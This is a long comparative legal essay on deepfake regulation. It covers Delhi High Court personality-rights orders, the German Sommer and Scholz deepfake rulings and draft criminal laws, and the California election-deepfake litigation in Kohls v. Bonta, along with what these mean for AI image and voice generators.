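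The deadlines attracted the most attention. A junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament in August 2026 that platforms now have three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful material after official notice, and two hours instead of 24 to deal with complaints about nudity or impersonation, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). A platform that does not comply can lose its safe harbour, the legal immunity for what its users post. With around a billion Indians online, as Hairsine (2026) writes in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, software will inevitably do most of the checking of complaints within two hours. Singh reports that free-speech advocates worry platforms will delete parody and political commentary to be safe, and that users will have little chance to object first.

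The High Court has set longer deadlines than the ministry's rules do. Justice Gedela gave the platforms 48 hours in Joshi's case, four days after the three-hour limit took effect. A month later, Justice Singh gave Character Technologies 36 hours, the old statutory period. Neither judge explained how the court's deadline fits with the ministry's.

Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported on 22 August that the IT ministry might soon make its own advisories, guidelines and standard procedures binding on platforms. If it does, officials could change what an AI company must block without amending the rules again.

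### How much unopposed orders are worth

All six Delhi orders discussed at length above are interim, and no one who had made a disputed depiction argued against the claims in any of them. The claimants were three film stars, a star's son, a podcaster with more than 22 million followers, and a guru. It is unclear how much law these orders establish.

Judges make the problem worse by citing provisional findings as authority for further provisional findings. Justice Gedela supported the Nandan order with an ex parte order that a colleague had granted the actor R. Madhavan a month earlier. Justice Singh supported the Sinha order with the Kapoor order, which she described as having "held" that a celebrity's right of endorsement is a major source of livelihood. Judges also reuse wording. In the Devgn order, Justice Arora wrote that celebrity status gives the claimant "proprietary rights over her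 personality". Devgn is a man, so the pronoun was presumably left over from an actress's case. The same standard clauses are unlikely to suit a chatbot, an hour-long film and a picture of a guru on a bicycle.

Google and Meta usually tell the court that they will comply rather than argue on behalf of the absent defendants, since complying costs them less than defending a fan account with 225 subscribers. The judge therefore hears detailed arguments on Article 21, while Article 19(1)(a) comes up only if the judge raises it, as Justice Arora did. *Galactus* shows that a contested hearing can end differently.

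Article 21 protects everyone's dignity, but the judges in these orders begin by establishing that the claimant is famous, because they are working from the right of publicity. They discuss awards and follower counts at length. A schoolteacher shown in a fake nude picture that pupils circulate has a far stronger claim to dignity than Kapoor has over a keychain, but cannot offer that evidence of fame.

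The judges justify acting without a hearing mainly by the need for speed. They reason that a deepfake does its damage in hours, money can't repair a reputation, and a mistaken order can be lifted. This is convincing for pornography and fraudulent endorsements, where it is hard to imagine what defence the maker could have offered. It is much less convincing for cartoon clips and devotional pictures, which could have stayed up for a few weeks while the court tried to find out who had posted them. Justice Arora in effect made this distinction.

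In the Devgn order, the judge also addressed claimants who go straight to court. She noted that some of the posts were five months old, that the rules at the time required platforms to act on such complaints within 24 hours, and that platforms rarely objected. She warned that future claimants who had not first used the complaints procedure might not get an ex parte order. That procedure is the best answer to the criticism that only celebrities benefit, because it is free and open to victims whether or not they are famous. Platforms now have two hours to act on complaints about nudity and impersonation.

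Defenders of the case law can also argue that celebrities have paid to establish principles that others can use. Hogan Lovells reads the Nandan order as extending protection to non-celebrities with a "noticeable presence" in entertainment. That is some progress, although Nandan is hardly an ordinary person, as the son of a film star and deputy chief minister. *Rajagopal* would be a better starting point for someone unknown, because the Supreme Court referred to any citizen's name and likeness while discussing the privacy of a man on death row.

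Justice Arora's warning has not obviously changed her colleagues' practice. Neither Justice Gedela, in Nandan's and Joshi's cases, nor Justice Singh, in Sinha's, recorded asking whether the claimant had tried the complaints procedure first. On 12 August 2026 Justice Singh heard another urgent application, from the actress Khushi Kapoor, with Google and Reddit among the companies represented (Delhi High Court, 2026).

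## Germany: altered images and political satire

In most of the Delhi cases only the claimant argued, but both sides argued in the leading German case on altered pictures. A business magazine defended its satire through the civil courts, and the man in the picture then took the dispute to the Federal Constitutional Court. The picture was a photomontage from 2000, long before generative AI, but the judges had to decide whether it matters that viewers cannot see what was changed, a question that also decides many deepfake disputes.

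### The general right of personality

The Basic Law contains no article on a person's image, voice or reputation. German judges derive a *general right of personality* from Articles 1(1) and 2(1). Article 1(1) guarantees human dignity. Article 2(1) gives everyone the right to develop their personality freely, as long as they do not violate the rights of others, the constitutional order or the moral law.

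The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, first recognised the general right of personality in 1954. A lawyer had written to a newspaper to demand a correction on behalf of Hjalmar Schacht, once Hitler's economics minister. The editors shortened the letter and printed it among the readers' letters, as if the lawyer were expressing his own opinion. The judges held that publishing someone's words in altered form can give the public a false picture of that person. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine printed an invented interview with her. German law therefore provided a remedy for fabricated quotations decades before voice cloning existed.

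Article 2 limits the general right of personality, which can therefore give way to other people's rights. Article 1 strengthens the protection as an intrusion comes closer to the core of the person. In practice claimants sue under ordinary law, mainly the Civil Code and a 1907 statute that requires consent to distribute a person's picture, with exceptions for contemporary history and a few other cases.

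Defendants rely on Article 5. Its first paragraph protects freedom of opinion, which general laws and the right to personal honour can limit. Its third paragraph protects freedom of art and has no written limits, so only other constitutional values can restrict it, as the Constitutional Court held in its *Mephisto* decision on a novel about a dead actor. Judges define art broadly, so a deepfake can easily qualify. Initiative kulturelle Integration's *Die große Freiheit der Kunst* (2024) explains the "open" concept, under which a work is art if people can keep drawing further meanings from it.

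German judges treat opinions differently from statements of fact. An opinion can be strongly protected even if it is harsh and unfair, but a false statement of fact has little protection.

### Ron Sommer's face

When Ron Sommer was chairman of Deutsche Telekom, the magazine *WirtschaftsWoche* illustrated a report on the company's financial situation with a picture of his head on another man's body. The figure wore a business suit and sat on a huge, crumbling, magenta T, looking up without a care.

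Sommer objected to the changes to his face rather than to the joke. He said that the magazine had lengthened his face, made his cheeks and chin fleshier, and made his skin paler. He also said that his head was too small and set too low on his shoulders, which gave him a short, thick neck. The magazine admitted only that it had stretched the head by about 5%, for technical reasons.

The regional court and the appeal court granted Sommer an injunction, but the Federal Court of Justice reversed them. It reasoned that judges must read a satire as a whole and that any reader could see this was a montage. It added that nobody expects a montage to be a faithful portrait, and that it was enough for readers to recognise Sommer.

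The Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfG 1 BvR 240/04* (2005) explains why that was wrong. The court first separated the message from its satirical form. The message was that Sommer sat enthroned and unconcerned on top of Telekom's problems, and Article 5 protected it as an opinion on a matter of public interest. The judges then examined the form by a more lenient standard, because satire works by distortion. The reasoning up to this point favored the magazine.

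The face, however, also conveyed what Sommer looked like. Viewers assume that a photograph shows a person's real appearance, whereas in a caricature they can see the distortion and discount it. The head on the T looked like an ordinary photograph, so if the features had been altered, readers would be left with a false belief about his appearance. The judges therefore treated a hidden alteration as a false statement of fact about the person. Freedom of opinion does not protect such a statement, because false information cannot help anyone form an accurate opinion. A satirical setting does not change that if readers cannot recognise the alteration as part of the satire.

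Readers who know that nobody really sat on a giant letter still have no reason to doubt that the person's chin is shown accurately. The Federal Court of Justice had assumed that readers who recognise a montage doubt every part of it.

Because the wrong lies in the falsehood, the judges thought it irrelevant whether the manipulator meant well or whether readers found the new face better or worse. Even a flattering retouch can violate the right. But nobody has a right to be seen only as they would like to see themselves, and changes caused by reproduction alone do not count. An alteration may also be too slight to count if only a close comparison with the original would reveal it.

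The Constitutional Court quashed the Federal Court of Justice's judgment and sent the case back for it to decide again under the new standard, so Sommer had not yet won. The lower courts had never settled how far the magazine had altered his face or whether readers could have noticed, and the Federal Court of Justice had left both questions open because it considered them irrelevant. DW's *German Court Limits Photo Manipulation* (2005) reported that the photograph had violated Sommer's rights, but the Constitutional Court found only that the civil judgment had violated them and that the photograph might have.

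The decision is stricter for image generators than it was for magazines. A photo editor can leave the face in a real photograph unchanged, but a generator builds the face from learned patterns, so it will almost certainly deviate from the real person. Read literally, the decision would make most photorealistic images of an identifiable person, but not drawings, false statements unless viewers can tell that the images are synthetic. A very good likeness might still pass as a trivial alteration.

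### The chancellor's speech

On 27 November 2023 the Center for Political Beauty, a group of German activist artists, published a video in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz appeared to announce that the government would seek a ban on the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). According to *Fallbeschreibung* (Friedrichs, 2025), the video opened with a convincing imitation of the Chancellery's logo and combined footage of a real address Scholz gave in 2022 with an AI-generated speech. The fake Scholz asked citizens to submit evidence against the AfD on a website. The artists wanted to push the government towards a ban. A government spokesman wrote on X that such deepfakes were no joke, and the group replied that the government was censoring a work of art.

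The artists deleted the video when the government asked, then uploaded a new version that had no federal eagle in the background, opened with the words "Politische Schönheit Originals" and had music under the speech. The government went to court over both versions, and on 13 February 2024 the Berlin regional court granted an interim injunction against them. Engleitner (2024), in *Berlin District Court grants injunction against distribution of deepfake video*, notes that the claim rested on the federal government's right to its own name under the Civil Code, not on Scholz's personality rights.

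The judges left open whether the videos were art, since they thought the government's right would prevail either way. They held that satire must be recognisable as satire, and that these videos failed this test because the voice and manner of speaking were too close to the chancellor's. The group's name at the start, the music and the mismatched lip movements did not dispel the impression of an official address.

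The result fits the Sommer decision. The artists were free to express their opinion that the AfD deserved a ban. But the video also contained a separate factual message, that the chancellor had announced one, and an ordinary viewer could not tell that this was false. The legal newsletter IRIS had summarised the Sommer order as concerning unmarked alterations. The Berlin judges went further by asking whether the mark on the second video worked.

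The choice of claimant is more troubling. A government used a private-law right against artists who were criticising its policy, and the court reasoned in part that fake news could undermine trust in the government's public relations. Sommer's right protected a person from a false picture of himself, but a government has no likeness of its own. The order is easier to defend on the narrower ground that people may not pass off their own statements as official ones, for example by sending out letters on Chancellery notepaper. Scholz could also have sued in his own name over words he never spoke, which would have put the case squarely within the general right of personality.

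The artists have a serious reply, which is that a hoax has to be believable for a moment to make its audience ask why they were so ready to believe it. Requiring satire to be recognisable while people are watching rules out that kind of art entirely. *Wie viel Unwahrheit verträgt die Kunst?* (2023), a Verfassungsblog commentary written before the ruling, still concluded that a ban on distribution would probably be a proportionate limit on freedom of art. That seems right for this video, since the group could make the same argument with an actor or a cartoon chancellor and lose only the moment of deception. But that moment may have been the point, so the loss to the artists was real.

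### How the Strasbourg criteria would apply

German judges must also respect the European Court of Human Rights, which developed its criteria largely through a long dispute with them. In the 1990s Princess Caroline of Monaco sued over magazine photographs of her daily life. The Federal Court of Justice barred pictures taken where she had withdrawn to a secluded corner of a garden restaurant, and the Constitutional Court ordered reconsideration of three that showed her with her children, but she lost on the rest. In 2004 the European Court held that this was too little protection, because the pictures contributed nothing to any debate of general interest. The German courts changed their approach, and the European Court approved the change in *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* in 2012.

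Several of the criteria in that judgment, such as the contribution to public debate and the prominence of the person, favour the Center for Political Beauty. Whether to ban a party with seats in parliament is a matter of major public importance, Scholz was the head of government, and the video showed him at work rather than in his private life. The magazine in the Sommer case could make much the same argument about Telekom.

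Falsehood weighs against both publishers, but it is hard to find in the 2012 list because Caroline's photographs were genuine. In *Axel Springer v. Germany*, a case decided the same day about newspaper reports on an actor's arrest for cocaine possession, the Strasbourg court named the truth of the information and the severity of the sanction as criteria. These two may matter most for synthetic depictions. They would support an order against a video that passes for a government announcement, but they would also favour a mild remedy, such as an unmissable label, if one would work.

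German courts give falsehood a more definite role than the Strasbourg court does, so their approach is easier to write down as a rule. A German judge who finds a hidden manipulation excludes that part of the work from the protection of free opinion before weighing the rest, whereas the Strasbourg court treats truth as one consideration among several.

### The doctor's advertisements

Fraudsters used the face and voice of Eckart von Hirschhausen, a physician and science journalist known from German television, in clips on Meta's platforms advertising weight-loss products he had nothing to do with. Nobody claimed that the clips were satire. The advertisers were out of reach, so he took Meta to court. According to MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video*, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled in urgent proceedings on 4 March 2025 that a host notified of an unlawful post must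 also block posts with equivalent content, without waiting for another notice.

The dispute was about who has to search for copies of an illegal post. Under EU law, a host is not liable for a user's post until it knows that the post is illegal, and governments may not oblige it to monitor everything its users upload. In a 2019 case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that national judges may still order a host to remove equivalent posts, as long as the host does not have to make its own legal assessment of each one. The host's duty therefore depends on how broadly "equivalent" is read. The Frankfurt judges spoke of "semantically identical" posts, and SKW Schwarz, the firm that represented Hirschhausen, explains that the term covers more than posts with identical text and image. A copy with a different crop, frame or colour filter is still covered.

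The same court had laid the groundwork a year earlier, in a case that the Green politician Renate Künast brought over a meme. The meme paired her picture with an invented quote saying that integration begins when Germans learn Turkish. HateAid (2024), an organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reports that the judges' main reason was that only the platform can find such posts and remove them quickly. Heuking's *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024) discusses how far a platform must then have people review individual cases. This is a fair concern, because a fact-checker who reposts the meme with the words "she never said this" has done nothing wrong, but the image is almost the same and matching software can easily miss the difference.

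Since then a Munich appeal court has applied the duty to fake profiles. Once a victim complains about one, the platform must also block later profiles that are identical or the same in substance, even at a new web address.

Matching is good at catching copies, but with generative AI a fraudster can, within minutes, make the fake Hirschhausen recommend a different product in another room and in new words, and the host may then need a fresh notice. The company that supplies the generator is better placed to stop such advertisements. A user who wants one has to supply the doctor's name, photograph or voice together with a sales pitch, which gives the model nearly everything it needs to recognise the problem. The rule "Do not produce a realistic video or voice of a real person recommending a product without evidence that they agreed" comes close to a usable specification. It would inconvenience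 some honest advertisers and the occasional parodist, but that is a small harm compared with patients buying medicine on a doctor's forged advice.

### Plans for a criminal offence

All of these are civil cases, in which the victim has to find a defendant and pay a lawyer. Prosecutors can use existing offences such as defamation, but these cover deepfakes only in part. Teichmann (2025), in *Strafrechtlicher Persönlichkeitsschutz vor Deepfakes*, traces the attempt to close this gap to a Bavarian proposal, which the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, adopted in July 2024. Chancellor Scholz forwarded the bill to the Bundestag. The bill, published by the Bundestag as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum strafrechtlichen Schutz von Persönlichkeitsrechten vor Deepfakes*, would have added a section 201b on "digital forgery" to the Criminal Code. The section applied the Sommer test to criminal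 law by covering computer-made content that appears to be a true recording of a person, with an exception for art, reporting and similar purposes. The bill lapsed at the end of that parliament. The explanation in a successor paper, Bundestag (2025), gives as examples deepfakes that discredit political opponents and "shock calls" in the AI-generated voice of a close relative.

The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, presented a broader draft law against digital violence in spring 2026, and the Cabinet adopted a revised version on 7 October. *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* (Köver, 2026) describes the main changes. Making or sharing sexualised images of someone without consent would be a crime, including images the offender has altered with software. So would running a fake account in another person's name if it is likely to seriously harm that person's reputation.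 The actress Collien Fernandes had pointed out that the spring draft would not have helped her against fake profiles. Victims could also require platforms to delete illegal content.

The spring draft also had a separate section 201b on deceptive content that is not sexual. The digital industry association BVDW (2026) welcomed it because it targets the harm from deception rather than the technology itself. The criminal lawyers Hoven, Friedrich and Schooltink (2026) found the provisions on sexual images mostly convincing but thought the one on deceptive content needed more work. The comedian Marc-Uwe Kling wants a broader rule and has petitioned two federal ministers to ban deepfakes of real people, because people can hardly recognise them as fake (JUN Legal, 2025). A flat ban would be easier for developers to follow than a test of deception, but it would restrict satirists more.

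AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, criticised the focus on deception for a different reason. It wants non-consensual deepfakes to be punishable even when they are labelled or plainly recognisable as AI, because offenders could otherwise escape punishment by adding a label. A submission from the Universität Würzburg helps clarify this disagreement by distinguishing two dangers. A deepfake can deceive people about what happened, and its realistic depiction can also cause harm whether or not anyone believes it. Sommer and Scholz were victims of deception. A woman shown in a fake pornographic video is harmed in both ways, and a label removes only the deception.

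The Bundesrat gave its view of the Cabinet's bill in November. heise online's *Bundesrat fordert strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses und Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the states find the bill too lax and want higher penalties and stricter rules for smart glasses. The bill still needs the Bundestag's approval.

### Would the audience take it for real?

For everything except sexual images, then, German law depends on whether a reasonable and unprejudiced audience would take the finished clip for a recording. This is easier for a model to judge than it sounds, because the model does not have to predict how a particular chat group will react, and much of the evidence is in the clip: photographic style, a natural voice, an official emblem, and the absence of anything absurd.

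The Scholz video shows where this fails. The artists needed AI only for the sound. A voice generator would have received a speech and a voice to imitate, while the eagle and the genuine footage came from elsewhere. The finished video was far more convincing than any of its parts, and the company behind the voice generator would never have seen it.

Missing context can also make a model too strict. A comedian may show a fake speech on stage after telling the audience that it is fake, and a teacher may use one in a lesson on manipulation. No reasonable person in either audience would be deceived. But the user's word is the model's only evidence of this setting, and the file may later reach people who were not told that it is fake.

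A developer could therefore ask the narrower question of whether an ordinary viewer who saw the output alone, with no caption or introduction, would take it for a real recording of this person. A system can apply this test when it generates the output. The test is stricter on comedians than the law is, though the Sommer and Scholz rulings suggest that the gap is smaller than it appears, because the judges in both cases looked for signs in the work itself that it was not real and gave little weight to its context. The Berlin court found an opening title, some music and poor lip movement too weak, which gives a rough measure of how clear the signs must be. Someone can also cut off a title in seconds, but a drawing of the chancellor would still be recognisable as a drawing after cropping.

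Careful viewers would usually agree on whether a clip looks like a recording, but less often on whether its content is believable. Believability is especially hard for a model to judge because it changes with the news. Germans were already debating an AfD ban when the fake video showed Scholz announcing one, and a model without information about that debate might have classified the speech as an obvious joke. It would be safer to judge by form. If the likeness or voice is realistic and the person never said the words, the model should offer a cartoon or decline. That rule would have stopped the Center for Political Beauty, as the court did. It would also stop realistic fakes that nobody could believe, such as a chancellor abolishing Mondays, though the Berlin judges gave no reason to forbid those.

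## California: election deepfakes and the First Amendment

German courts treat a hidden alteration as an unprotected false statement, whereas American law protects many falsehoods. In 2024, California passed two statutes restricting realistic falsehoods about elections. In August 2025, a federal judge in Sacramento held that one violated the First Amendment and that the other conflicted with a federal law protecting internet platforms.

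The dispute began on 26 July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes it as Harris's campaign advertisement with altered audio. An imitation of her voice says she is "the ultimate diversity hire" and spent four years learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet". Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day without calling it a parody, and his post drew over 100 million views. Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in an advertisement like this one should be illegal. He signed the two statutes, AB 2839 and AB 2655, on 17 September, and Kohls sued that day.

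### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 restricted "materially deceptive" content in election communications. Judge John Mendez (2025) explains in *Kohls v. Bonta* that this meant audio or visual media intentionally created or modified by digital means, so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The law barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing such content if it showed a candidate doing or saying something invented and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Similar bans covered fakes of officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban on fakes of candidates applied for 120 days before any Californian election, and the others applied for the same period and for 60 days afterwards.

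Satire and parody were lawful only with a label stating that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as the largest other text. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a timeline by Kohls's lawyers, legislators first included an outright exception for parody, then replaced it with this rule.

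The state and anyone who received the content could sue. Recipients could claim damages and legal fees, even from someone who had only republished it. A Harris supporter who saw the video could therefore have sued both Kohls and a neighbour who had shared it.

### A mock advertisement and a false medal

The case depends heavily on two Supreme Court precedents. In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock liqueur advertisement in which the Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell recalled losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A small-print disclaimer said the advertisement was not to be taken seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the advertisement for fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court unanimously set the award aside. It held that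 a public figure cannot recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless the parody contains a false statement of fact published with actual malice. The Court rejected outrageousness as the test because it would let jurors punish speech according to their own tastes.

*Hustler* therefore protects invented words that nobody believes. The Harris video is harder, because some viewers might have believed it.

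*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a lie that was meant to be believed. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who held the Medal of Honor. Six justices voted to strike down the law he was charged under, but for different reasons. Four held that falsehood alone does not remove First Amendment protection, and pointed out that the government could publish a list of real medal-holders. Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan applied a more lenient test and thought that a narrower law, aimed at lies causing specific harm, might survive. All six accepted that the state can punish some kinds of lie, such as defamation, fraud, perjury and the impersonation of government officers.

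*Alvarez* left room for laws against harmful lies, and California built its defence there.

### California's defence

The state argued that AB 2839 punished only knowing falsehoods that do tangible harm, as defamation and fraud laws do. The law applied to a fake only if a reasonable person would take it for a real recording and the distributor acted with malice. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, robocalls imitating President Joe Biden's voice had already urged people not to vote. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes can change how people vote or keep them from voting, are "sticky", and spread too fast for a government to correct.

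The state argued that the statute did not cover Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs, because obvious parody does not pass for an authentic record. If it did cover them, the state said, they only had to add a label, which it compared to the disclosures that election law already requires about who paid for an advertisement. The state also argued that if the label was too large, the judge could strike out the rule on text size and keep the rest, and that the statute's valid applications outweighed any unconstitutional ones.

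This is a serious defence, particularly on the speed of deepfakes. Its weakest part is the claim that parody was safe. In 2024 the state had told the court that a voter who came across the Harris video could have concluded it was real. If "malice" means what it does in defamation law, the malice requirement would not have protected Kohls much either, because a parodist always knows the words are invented.

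### Why AB 2839 failed

Mendez had granted Kohls an interim injunction in October 2024. By the final ruling, on 29 August 2025, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian lawyer, had joined the case. Mendez first found that the statute was content-based because it applied only to false depictions of candidates, officials and voting. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one, such as a generated clip of Harris rescuing a drowning child. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which American courts treat with even more suspicion than other content-based rules. The statute also set easier rules for candidates and broadcasters than for people like Kohls.

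AB 2839's restriction to damaging falsehoods is not conclusive evidence of viewpoint discrimination, since libel law has the same limit. But libel law protects reputation, while AB 2839 also protected candidates' "electoral prospects", and most campaign speech is intended to damage an opponent's prospects.

The judge rejected the comparison with defamation and fraud. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and only the person defamed can sue for defamation. AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, and it let almost anyone sue. Even the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, conceded that the statute went further than the laws against impersonating officials or misusing a person's likeness.

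Strict scrutiny followed, and both sides agreed that it applied. California passed the first half of the test, because Mendez found that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. It failed the second half, because it had not used the least restrictive means. The judge named several alternatives:

- People depicted in deepfakes can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or breach of copyright.
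- The legislature could punish only falsehoods that actually obstruct, coerce or intimidate voters.
- It could limit the law to checkable facts, such as the time, place and manner of voting.
- It could let only candidates who have suffered actual harm sue.
- Fact-checkers and other speakers can reply, as users of X do by attaching notes to misleading posts, and the state could pay for public education about AI.

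California had to prove that these would not work, and Mendez found that it had not tried them.

His reasoning is convincing for the Harris video, which became famous within days and had more than three months of campaigning ahead of it. It is weaker for a fake released just before a vote, like the Connolly clip, because a rebuttal the following week or a libel judgment years later could not have helped a voter who stayed at home. But the law the judge suggested, about voting facts, would cover much of that clip, which announced that the election was off. Such a law would also have covered the robocalls, though not Kohls's video.

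The state had asked Mendez to weigh the statute's valid applications against its invalid ones, as judges do when they consider overbreadth. He held that this weighing could not save a law that discriminates by viewpoint, because the discrimination affects every application. He added that the invalid applications would outnumber the valid ones anyway.

### The label that would kill the joke

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things. Mendez treated the parody label as compelled speech in a creative work and applied strict scrutiny, rejecting the lighter test for election disclosures. On Kohls's video, text of the required size would have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He cited an earlier appeals court ruling against a health warning that had to cover only 20% of a soft-drink advertisement.

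He also refused to strike down only the text-size rule and keep the label requirement. The remaining law would have required humorists, but not people who meant to deceive, to label their work.

The judge became stricter about labelling rules over time. In October 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California said that narrowly drawn labelling rules could be constitutional. It left in force the rule for audio-only material, which required a spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes. The 2025 ruling struck that rule down too, because it appeared in the section on candidates who depict themselves and so singled out one group of speakers. Neither decision rules out a small label on all realistic synthetic depictions, but a legislature would have to defend it under strict scrutiny if it covered political satire. In Berlin, by contrast, the artists behind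 the fake speech by Olaf Scholz lost partly because their signals that it was fake were too weak.

Mendez's last ground was vagueness, since a law must tell people what it forbids. A fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might please that candidate's base and alienate everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it harms the candidate's prospects. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position. A usable specification for an AI model must be similarly clear. If the state's lawyer could not apply the rule to the video that prompted it, a model could hardly do so in a few seconds.

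The final order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from enforcement of AB 2839, whereas the interim order had protected everyone. Other speakers can cite the ruling, but other judges do not have to follow it.

### Why AB 2655 fell without a ruling on speech

AB 2655 applied to websites and apps with at least a million Californian users. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes its duties. Platforms had to give Californians an easy way to report materially deceptive content and answer each report within 36 hours. During the 120 days before an election, they had to remove correctly reported content within 72 hours, along with any copies they later discovered. Earlier in the six months before an election, they had to label such content instead. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could go to court if they disagreed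 with a platform's decision, but nobody could sue a platform under the statute for removing too much. The statute exempted satire and parody but did not define them.

X Corp. and the video site Rumble challenged AB 2655 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with that section. Mendez ruled for the platforms from the bench on 5 August 2025. The parties agreed that X and Rumble were online services and that the posts came from their users, so he only had to decide whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers. He found that it did, because deciding whether to take down a post is what publishers do and adding a label resembles editing. He found that the reporting duty existed only to support the removal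 and labeling duties, and that it also conflicted with a separate part of Section 230 that protects companies when they give users tools for restricting objectionable material.

The judge thought the statute almost impossible to obey. Platforms would have needed to know what at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, and perhaps several hundred thousand elected officials nationwide, had and had not said.

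The judge did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment because he had already ruled for the platforms on Section 230. The three satirists still had constitutional claims, but they accepted the state's promise not to enforce the statute against any online service. According to *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (Bursch, Scruggs and colleagues, 2026), that promise ends if the appeal court sets aside the Section 230 judgment. The constitutional question would then return. AB 2655 used nearly the same definition and the same test of electoral harm as AB 2839.

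Section 230 may not protect the company whose AI makes a deepfake. It covers information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model synthesised Harris's voice at least arguably helped create Kohls's video, unlike a company that only hosts it. Mendez did not have to consider this because AB 2655 was aimed at hosts. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in August 2026 that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity, as Cope (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. A developer that lost this argument early might therefore have to pay for a whole trial before it could appeal.

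### The appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025, as case No. 25-6138, and filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026. The opposing briefs concern only AB 2655 and quote three main arguments from the state. The first is that the statute leaves platforms no editorial choice over illegal deepfakes, so it does not treat them as publishers. The second is that platforms need only respond to reports, not monitor all posts. The third is that the duty comes from the general obligation to obey the law and has nothing to do with publishing.

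Kurtzberg and colleagues reply that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's editorial choice. They note that the duty to find and remove copies involves monitoring, and that every statute creates a duty to obey the law, so the third argument would leave Section 230 with almost no effect. I think they are right about the first and third arguments, since a state could otherwise escape Section 230 by making its demands absolute.

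The state also compares AB 2655 to laws against distributing child sexual abuse material offline, which everyone agrees states may pass. Cohn (2026) responds in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* that a federal court has already blocked a state from applying such a law to online hosts. The comparison is also weak because the First Amendment protects much of what AB 2655 covered but does not protect child sexual abuse material.

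Bursch and colleagues also ask the court to strike down the statute under the First Amendment. They cite an expert who found that deepfakes have small or statistically insignificant effects on people's beliefs and political attitudes, and the state's own expert conceded that research on the subject is limited. To show how badly people can judge satire, they note that the fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources on a Babylon Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before concluding that it had no basis in fact, and only later classified it as satire. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's timeline ends with the answering briefs of 11 March 2026 and lists no decision.

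### Minnesota's law survives for now

Ten days after Kohls sued California, he and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, challenged her state's similar law in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The law, passed in 2023, makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the run-up to an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them.

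The trial judge refused an interim injunction in January 2025. She found that Kohls had no standing to seek one because the statute did not cover his videos, which he labelled as parody. Franson had waited sixteen months after the law passed, which suggested that the harm to her was not urgent. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit left the law in force because the challengers had delayed. Kohls had not delayed in California, where he sued on the day the governor signed that state's law.

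The Minnesota decision did not settle whether the statute is constitutional, so it does not contradict Mendez's. But the cases differ on the video. California conceded that a voter might think it was real, while the Minnesota judge thought the label put Kohls's work outside Minnesota's law, which, like California's, depends on what a reasonable person would believe.

In April 2025, X Corp. also challenged the same Minnesota statute, which is separate from the state's ban on nudification tools. On 30 January 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii ruled for The Babylon Bee in its challenge to that state's election deepfake law. Before the November 2026 midterms, Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

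### What a developer may still refuse

The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so a developer can refuse to imitate Harris's voice, even under a rule that would be unconstitutional as a statute. It may even have a constitutional right to refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about what to show in its feeds as protected expression, though it did not consider a model's refusals. The choice has to be the developer's own, because the Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them.

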